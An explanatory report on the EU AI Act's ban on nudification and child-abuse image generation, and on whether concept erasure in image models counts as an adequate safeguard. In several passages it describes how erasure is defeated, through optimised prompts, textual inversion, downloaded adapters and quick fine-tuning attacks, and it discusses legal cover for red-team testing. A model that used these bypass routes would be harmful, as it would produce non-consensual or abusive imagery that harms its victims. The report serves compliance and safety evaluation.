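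National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, people can complain to these authorities or go to court themselves. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For large companies the limit is the higher of the two figures, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

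### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 gives the most detail. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no obligations. Recital 12's examples of safeguards include data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, limits on use, and systems for detecting and reporting abuse. Concept erasure is not listed, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a developer can still rely on erasure but will have to show that it works.

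Many of the listed measures, such as filters and limits on use, do little once a developer has published the weights. Erasure, like data cleaning and refusal training, at least affects the weights themselves.

Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. The best published erasure method would therefore not be enough if it still failed too often. "Demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs evidence. A test with plain prompts would be weak evidence, because the recital covers known misuse and foreseeable ways of getting round the safeguards.

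The recital is more lenient than the article it explains. Paragraph 1a refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts a sufficient reduction. Neither gives a numerical threshold. Suppose attempts to misuse an online image generator used to produce prohibited output half the time, and now succeed once in 10,000 tries. The provider could fairly call that a large reduction, but a million attempts would still produce about 100 prohibited images, and a regulator might consider that outcome reproducible.

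Erasure is also poorly suited to a rule based on consent. Under point (ba), whether an explicit picture of an adult is prohibited can depend entirely on whether that person agreed to it, and editing the weights cannot determine that. Erasing celebrities' names would not help much, because users of nudification apps supply a photograph of the victim. A developer would probably have to erase all realistic nudity or check consent some other way. For systems intended to produce intimate material, recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

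Consent is irrelevant to child sexual abuse material. However, a model can combine separate concepts to produce this material, so erasing one of them may not be enough, and erasing them all could make the model much less useful.

### A prompt, an adapter and a fine-tune

Suppose a developer relies on erasure to keep a general image model from producing prohibited material, and someone defeats the erasure with an optimised prompt. A prompt doesn't change the system, so the developer could hardly call the attack a significant technical modification. The remaining questions are whether the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible, and whether the safeguards were adequate.

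Researchers had published several prompt-search programs by 2024, so a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee this kind of attack. Once someone posts a working prompt, anyone can reuse it. The case is less clear if an attacker needed thousands of queries to find the prompt and never shared it, because the regulation does not specify whether the developer must foresee the particular prompt or only the type of attack. Textual inversion is also hard to classify. It leaves the weights unchanged, but the user has to load an artificial word vector, which many interfaces do not accept.

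The law is least clear about downloaded adapters, because paragraph 1a doesn't specify whose effort counts, the user's or the adapter maker's. An adapter adjusts the model's weights, so adding one sounds like a significant modification. But the adapter's maker has already done the technical work, and the user may only have to download a file and select it from a menu.

The answer may depend on the product. If a website lets users choose or upload adapters, that is one of the "user-facing functionalities" that can make prohibited output foreseeable. A developer who only publishes weights has a better argument that the person who made the adapter modified the system. But adapters for adult content are already common on public websites, so the developer could not easily claim that their use was unforeseeable.

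The person who made the adapter might also be responsible. If they supply it together with a model to produce prohibited material, they are probably the provider of a banned system. This is less certain if they publish only the adapter, because an adapter cannot generate anything by itself.

The original developer's defense is strongest when someone has custom fine-tuned the model. Collecting pictures and training the model on them is probably a significant technical modification. If prohibited output requires such a modification, the developer has not broken the ban, even if the erasure was easy to reverse.

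But the regulation does not define "significant" in terms of time, cost, skill or the number of weights changed. Liu and Zhang's attacks took only minutes. If someone built a program that ran such an attack with one click, fine-tuning would take the user little more effort than installing an adapter.

Harmless fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept by accident. Under Recital 12, the ban on use does not cover accidental generation. But a company that fine-tunes a model and sells the result may become a provider, and would then need adequate safeguards of its own.

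The ban also may not apply to weights published by themselves. Article 5 covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other components such as a user interface. A developer could therefore argue that a file of weights is only a model. But recital 12 mentions open-source releases when discussing corrective measures, and the Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to Article 5.

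The Commission may settle some of these questions. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. The Commission published draft guidelines on these bans on 2 December 2026 and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The final version will give only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice will have final authority over what the bans mean.

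### Who is responsible when someone defeats a safeguard?

One argument for holding developers responsible is that they can prevent misuse before anyone is harmed. Victims may never find out who made an image but can often identify the company behind the tool. If responsibility always passed to the person who defeated a safeguard, a developer could release a model with a token safeguard and blame its users for any misuse.

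The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the older prohibitions similarly. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025), providers must not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to be used for a prohibited purpose, and must take steps to prevent foreseeable misuse.

The argument for limiting the developer's responsibility is that someone who deliberately defeats a safeguard has chosen to cause the harm, and the developer of an open model cannot see or stop them. The law firm Freshfields notes that the 2025 guidelines expect deployers not to bypass a provider's safeguards. It also suggests that providers of general-purpose systems may find the demands on them particularly hard to meet.

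Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) wrote *Addition to the AI Act* before legislators had agreed on the final text. They welcomed the proposed ban on non-consensual material but called for care over liability and legitimate uses. If developers were responsible for every possible modification of their models, they might stop publishing capable image models, including ones people use for lawful work.

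Under the regulation, a deployer who defeats a safeguard to produce prohibited material breaks the ban, but this does not excuse a provider whose safeguards were inadequate. The provider should also respond when people report bypassing the safeguards.

This works well for a company that runs its own system, because the company can block a reported prompt for all users. A developer who has released open weights can't correct the copies people already have. Recital 12 allows for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system.

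### Testing without breaking the law

Testers who try to produce child sexual abuse material may break the law themselves. Point (bb) makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people who have a lawful reason for conduct that would otherwise be criminal. Under Recital 13, this exception includes legitimate red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) done to check compliance with the ban.

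However, the recital cannot create a defence that national law does not provide, so a developer with testers in several countries needs to check the law in each. Point (ba) has no matching exception for testing, though testers could use pictures of adults who have given explicit consent.

Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exemption gives no protection from criminal law, and it may not cover the re-tests that a developer needs to run after release.

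In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise organisations, such as AI developers and child-safety groups, to test whether models can produce abuse imagery. Authorised testers could test for the actual concept instead of a harmless proxy. But the proposal does not require developers to show that their safeguards are durable.

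### Do other rules require durable erasure?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring evidence that a safeguard can withstand tampering. Its chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, commits signatories to safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. Signatories must also consider how they will release the model.

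The code does not set a number of training steps or a maximum recovery rate. The chapter covers only the most capable models and the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so it is relevant to unlearning hazardous knowledge but not to erasing a painter's style. Signing is voluntary, and such codes have "limited legal effect", according to recital 41.

Data-protection law requires some evidence that erasure lasts in certain cases. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but it contains no test for AI models. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024. Under that opinion, a developer who wants to treat a model as anonymous must show that the chance of extracting personal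 data from it is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

Like a test for removal, this standard covers attempts to extract data from the model as well as ordinary queries. If a developer erases someone's name but harmless fine-tuning brings back their face, the developer will struggle to argue that the model no longer holds that person's data. The opinion does not require a particular fine-tuning test or a comparison with a model that never learned the concept. It allows authorities to consider ordering a developer to delete a whole model it built with unlawfully processed data, if less drastic measures would not work.

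California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It lets developers choose their own tests, so it does not require evidence that unlearning is durable. But it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer would risk violating this prohibition if it told the public that it had permanently removed knowledge of biological weapons after its own tests had restored that knowledge.

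Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could compare a developer's claims about unlearning with its test records, but an audit requirement doesn't by itself specify how tamper-resistant unlearning must be.

### Claims a developer could support

Developers can make useful claims if they specify the model, the attacker's access and budget, and the result. The table gives examples for a model with Van Gogh's style erased. The numbers are invented, and a developer would need test results to support claims like these.

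| What the attacker can do | Wording that suitable evidence could support |
|---|---|
| Type ordinary prompts | "We tested version 2 with 300 independently written prompts that asked for Van Gogh's style. Our classifier found the style in none of the images, so we estimate that it would find it at most about 1% of the time for prompts like these." |
| Search for prompts through the interface | "An outside team made 50,000 queries over two weeks under our normal account limits. None of the prompts it found produced the style in more than 2% of new images." |
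| See the weights and optimise inputs | "We gave five named input attacks the weights and 24 hours each on one graphics card. None recovered the style more than two percentage points more often than it did from a never-learned control." |
| Change the weights | "We ran 12 named fine-tuning attacks with up to 500 pictures and 5,000 steps. Even the fastest took at least 80% as much training to restore the style as it took to teach it to a never-learned control." |

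A developer's claim about erasure should match the access people will have to the model. A company that runs the model itself can reasonably rely on tests of prompts and queries. A company that publishes the weights also needs to address fine-tuning. For the EU ban, a developer would also be sensible to test popular public adapters and report those results separately, since a regulator may or may not count the adapters as significant modifications.

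Few current erasure methods could support a claim that a concept stays erased after someone changes the model's weights. If a method can't, the developer can still write, "This edit suppresses Van Gogh's style in response to the prompts we tested. Anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to restore it quickly." This claim is modest, but a buyer or regulator can use it to see where other safeguards are needed.

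Current evidence does not support the claims that a concept has been "permanently removed" or that "the model cannot produce this style", because tests cover only a limited set of attacks and attack budgets.

A low score on ordinary questions is not enough to support claims like "the model has forgotten" or "the knowledge is no longer in the weights." A developer would also have to compare the erased model with a control model that never learned the concept, using several kinds of attack on both, and should still state the attack budget.

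A developer should also avoid calling an erased model "certified" or "tamper-proof", because no existing certificate for concept erasure covers changes to the weights. It should not claim that erasing the concept makes the model compliant with Article 5 either, since compliance depends on the whole system, including how the provider responds to reports that the erasure has failed.
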